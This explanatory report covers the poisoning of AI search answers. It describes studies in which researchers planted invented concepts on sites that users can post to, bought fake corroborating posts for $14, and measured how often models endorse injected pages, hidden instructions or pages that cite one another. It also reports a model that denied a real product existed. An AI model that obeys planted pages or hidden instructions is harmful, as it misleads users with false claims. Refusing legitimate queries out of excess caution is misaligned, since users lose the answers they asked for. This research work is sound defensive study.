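Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran a more systematic test at Fudan University. In March 2026 they put 120 questions to ten AI search tools and recorded which sites each tool cited. Between six and ten of each tool's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish.

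In April they posted articles on nine such sites. The articles covered an invented concept called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", whether AI would replace junior programmers within five years, and an invented keyboard. Each article contained made-up names or numbers that had not appeared in any tool's answers before, so the researchers could recognise their own material in later answers. They then asked every tool five questions per topic each day for a week.

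Eight of the ten tools cited the made-up concept, including all four English-language ones. The table covers those four and two Chinese tools. It counts answers from the first day a tool cited the posts on that topic, which leaves out the days before the tool had found them:

| Tool | Cited the concept | Repeated a planted detail about it | Cited the opinion posts | Cited the keyboard posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
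| Grok | 30 of 32 | 17 of 32 | None | None |
| Google AI | 15 of 33 | 2 of 33 | None | None |
| Perplexity | 13 of 35 | 0 of 35 | 4 of 35 | None |
| ChatGPT | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | None | None |
| Doubao | 30 of 35 | 23 of 35 | None | 9 of 35 |
| Qwen | None | None | 10 of 35 | 20 of 35 |

Over the week and across all three topics, 176 of 1,004 answers cited the posts and 75 repeated a planted detail. Citations are therefore a poor measure of influence. Perplexity, for example, linked to the concept posts 13 times without repeating any of their invented details.

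Competition is the most likely reason for the difference between topics. Many people had already written about AI and programmers, so the new posts were a small part of what a search could return. The keyboard was as fictional as the concept, but the questions were about which keyboard to buy, and the tools could answer with many real ones. However, Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* notes that the topic, the amount of competition and the type of question all changed together, so the study can't separate their effects.

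In a follow-up, Liu, Hong and colleagues tested ten more fictional topics, including products, food and places, with one post on each of three sites. For nine of the ten topics, at least one answer cited a post or repeated a planted detail, and 32% of 2,100 answers cited the posts.

### Where the page is and how many there are

The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. For five little-known travel destinations, the researchers put one article on a site the tools often cited and a matching article on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first every time. The best of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts to appear in answers, and a self-hosted WordPress site had no citations after 40 posts.

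This seems to conflict with Germain's success on a personal website. But Germain's page had no competitor, while the WordPress posts competed with a matching article the researchers had already published on a better-placed site.

Invented topics with more posts on Sohu, an often-cited Chinese site, received more citations, but with diminishing returns. The topic with 1 post received 24 citations, the one with 5 posts received 65, and the one with 20 posts received 128. Because the topics were different, part of the increase may come from the topics themselves.

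The researchers deleted every article after eleven days, but Doubao still cited the deleted concept posts on each of the next four days. A designer can shorten this delay by checking that a page still exists before passing a stored copy to the generator, which requires one web request per page.

The researchers also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented scientific method. Within 28 minutes the firm had published 13 posts on five sites, and within another hour Doubao had cited one of them and repeated its planted details. One purchase can't show how often such services succeed, but it shows that a handful of apparently separate sources can be bought for $14.

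### The Pravda network and data voids

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread and found that they repeated the claims 33% of the time. NewsGuard took this as evidence that the volume of the network's material was influencing the chatbots' answers.

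Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this later in 2025, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. The four chatbots they tested repeated disinformation in 5% of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%, mostly while describing the claims as unverified or disputed. The researchers concluded that the chatbots referred to these sites when reliable ones had not covered the subject. The two studies used different chatbots and questions, so 33% and 5% are not estimates of the same rate.

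The results from Fudan fit the data-void explanation better, since new posts did poorly where much discussion already existed. This offers only modest reassurance, because a campaign can create its own void by inventing a story that no reliable outlet has had time to check. The two explanations also call for different remedies. Grouping the copies should remove most of the effect if it comes from volume, but in a data void, grouping a thousand articles under one origin still leaves that origin as the only evidence.

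Repeated sources can mislead an AI search product even when nobody intends to manipulate it. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*, the search consultant Lily Ray describes asking Perplexity for industry news and reading about a September 2025 Google update that never happened. Perplexity cited two marketing agencies' blogs. Ray suspects that the false claim began in one AI-written article and that other automated sites copied it.

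Respectable authors can also copy false claims. In 2024 a researcher posted two papers about an invented disease, at least one of which stated that it was entirely made up. Within weeks Microsoft's Copilot was calling the disease an "intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to ThePrint. Smithsonian Magazine reports that some scientists later cited the papers, apparently without reading them. A system that counted those citing articles as separate evidence would wrongly find growing support for the disease's existence.

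### Shopping questions

In September 2026 the brand-protection company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five kinds of shopping question about 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it.

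Podqi flagged 718 of the 4,437 sites it checked as "risky". unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026) breaks these down into 351 suspected fakes and 367 inactive addresses, which a fraudster could buy but which may never have harmed anyone. Podqi also wrote the questions itself and included brands that counterfeiters often copy, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary shoppers encounter such sites. Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas en hasta 15%* (2026) notes that Podqi sells protection against fake shops and that one of the brands was its client.

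Questions about a brand's regional websites produced a risky site 16% of the time, the highest rate of the five kinds of question. Clubic's *Chatbots IA* adds that this happened even for about 40 brands that have no regional shop. The correct answer for those brands is that no such site exists, but hardly anyone publishes a page saying so. A fake site with the country's name in its address therefore has few competing pages. Answers about large brands, which have much more written about them online, included risky sites about half as often.

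A data void can also form when good sources disappear. In June 2026 the scam-checking firm Ask Silver found two clones of the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley's website among the sources of a ChatGPT answer. According to Infobae, OpenAI said it had removed both from its search index. Removing those two sites does not block new clones at other addresses.

### A controlled test with real search results

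Product tests mix up two questions, whether the system finds a planted page and whether it believes the page:

share of answers affected = share in which the planted page is retrieved × share of those in which the model endorses it

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, measured only the second part. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, each with a product or service for the attacker to promote, and saved the real Google results. They then replaced one or three of the top ten results with invented pages. The thirteen models tested could run any number of searches before answering. Each model answered every question seven times, once with clean results and once under each of six kinds of attack, for a total of 308 cases per model.

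Overall, attacks succeeded from 0% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The kind of attack made a large difference:

| What the attacker placed in the results | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false search summary above a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
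| Three agreeing pages of different kinds | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% | 65.9% |

These rates assume that the attacker's page already appears in the search results. If a planted institutional page appeared in a fifth of searches, Gemini 3 Flash would endorse its claim in about 0.2 × 27.3%, or 5.5%, of answers.

In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, success rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two agreeing pages and 77% with three. Two or three copies of the same institutional page did no better than one, and moving the planted pages up or down the results made no significant difference. Copying had strong effects in the controlled experiments. The difference may be because these models also had at least seven genuine results to read. The test covered only one model, which newer ones have since replaced.

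The researchers call the agreeing pages distinct sources, but one attacker wrote them all, which no check for copied text would reveal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini's robustness, at 0.8%, seems less reassuring because the model searched little and appears to have relied on what it had learned in training.

Instructing the models to scrutinise and cross-check sources made attacks less likely to succeed but did not stop them all. The attack success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. Chen and colleagues also found that when three pages cited one another, 15% of the attacks that failed still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's claim.

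### When one page is all the evidence

Most of the remedies in the earlier sections compare documents with one another. If the hot-dog page is the only relevant result, the system has no copies to remove, no order to shuffle and no opposing stance to balance. Voting has one voter. The system can still change what it does with a claim that has a single origin, and it has a few ways to do so:

| Rule | Who is the best hot-dog eater among tech journalists? | When does a newly opened café close? |
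|---|---|---|
| None | Names Germain | Gives the time |
| Attribute the claim | Reports that Germain's own website ranks Germain first, and that no other source turned up | Gives the time, according to the café's website |
| Require two independent origins | Declines to answer | Declines to answer |
| Require two, except for plain facts about the publisher | Declines to answer | Gives the time, according to the café's website |

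The last rule works because the café is the best source on its own closing time, but Germain is a poor source on how he compares with other people. The same distinction would let a system discount the rankings in company blogs that put their own product first, while still using the prices and addresses they give.

Requiring a minimum number of origins for a claim helps only if the system counts origins properly, using evidence from outside the text where it can. Counting websites is too easy to defeat. The $14 purchase put one invented claim on five sites, which would meet any minimum up to five. The rule does stop the cheapest attack, which uses a single page.

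Attributing a claim to its source inconveniences users less than withholding an answer. The Decoder describes a parody medical paper about an invented "Kyloren syndrome" that Google's AI Overview presented as fact. ChatGPT's search instead explained that the term came from a parody article, which was all readers needed to know. The attribution has to be in the sentence itself, since people click on links less often when an AI summary appears above them.

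Vague warnings are also inadequate. In an example from Clubic, ChatGPT warned that cheap copies of Birkenstock sandals were common, then cited a defunct Birkenstock sales site as a source. A useful warning would have named that site.

Declining to answer is safest where a wrong answer could harm someone's finances or health, but products have been bad at it. When the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight search tools on news articles, they generally gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining, according to Columbia Journalism Review. A designer can't rely on the generator to decide when to decline, and should have software count the sources' origins and choose the form of the answer. None of the studies cited here has tested such a rule in a working product.

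### Who loses when one source is not enough

Most claims with a single source are probably honest. Suppose 100 questions can each be answered from only one page, and manipulators wrote five of those pages. A system that requires two independent sources avoids five false answers but withholds 95 true ones. A system that answers from one source and names it gives all 95 true answers, but also repeats the five false claims, each attributed to its source.

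Small and new businesses would be among those most harmed if AI search tools rejected brands they couldn't corroborate. The marketing firm Ahrefs invented a brand called Xarumei, built a website for it and questioned several AI tools about it. Ahrefs reports in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* that Gemini and Google's AI Mode often refused to treat the brand as real because they couldn't find it in search results or training data. That was the right response to Xarumei, but a real company that opened last week would also have little presence in either.

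Caution can also lead a model to deny that real things exist. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant, with no attack in the search results. In 8 of 10 cases the model denied that OpenClaw or a way to extend it existed, and it never gave a useful answer. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well. When the researchers planted three pages about an invented add-on, Claude refused every time, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended installing it every time.

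New research findings have one source by definition. A two-origin rule would have kept the Borota experiment on caffeine out of every answer in 2014 and Perry's failed replication out of every answer in 2019. Given how the later experiments turned out, omitting the Borota experiment might not have been a great loss, but omitting Perry's replication would have left readers with only the press coverage.

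Local news has a similar problem. If only one newspaper sends a reporter to a council meeting, every other account of the vote probably derives from that report. A system that correctly groups these accounts would block the story for having only one origin, even though it would let the story pass if it mistook the copies for independent sources. The better a system is at finding common origins, the more it needs an exception for firsthand sources.

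### What companies say they do

In May 2026 Google expanded its definition of spam, which already covered attempts to raise a page's ranking, to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land (2026) dates the change to 15 May and describes it as extending existing rules to AI answers, without adding new ones. According to an earlier version of Google's policy page, the company finds violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers, and offending sites may rank lower.

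The rule gives Google grounds to act against a page like Germain's, but it does not require Google to have a minimum amount of evidence before an AI answer states something as fact. A page that contains an honest mistake does not violate the rule, and the rule applies only to Google Search. In a data void, ranking a page lower may change little, because the page can still be the best match for the question.

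The other companies have said more about their aims than their methods. Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. After the shopping study, OpenAI said it was improving its protections, Google pointed to the links that let users check Gemini's answers, and Perplexity said it had never claimed to be 100% accurate.

The shopping study does not establish that Google's rule caused Gemini's low figure. The study took place four months after the change, but Podqi ran no matching test before May, and its analysts could not explain the gap between the products. In July, the firm Searchable published a test of questions about British retailers, which Infobae also describes. It found faults in 5% of Gemini's answers, 4% of ChatGPT's and 10% of Perplexity's, so Gemini's lead over ChatGPT did not hold for this set of questions. Testing whether a particular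 safeguard works would require running the same product with and without it, which only the companies can do.
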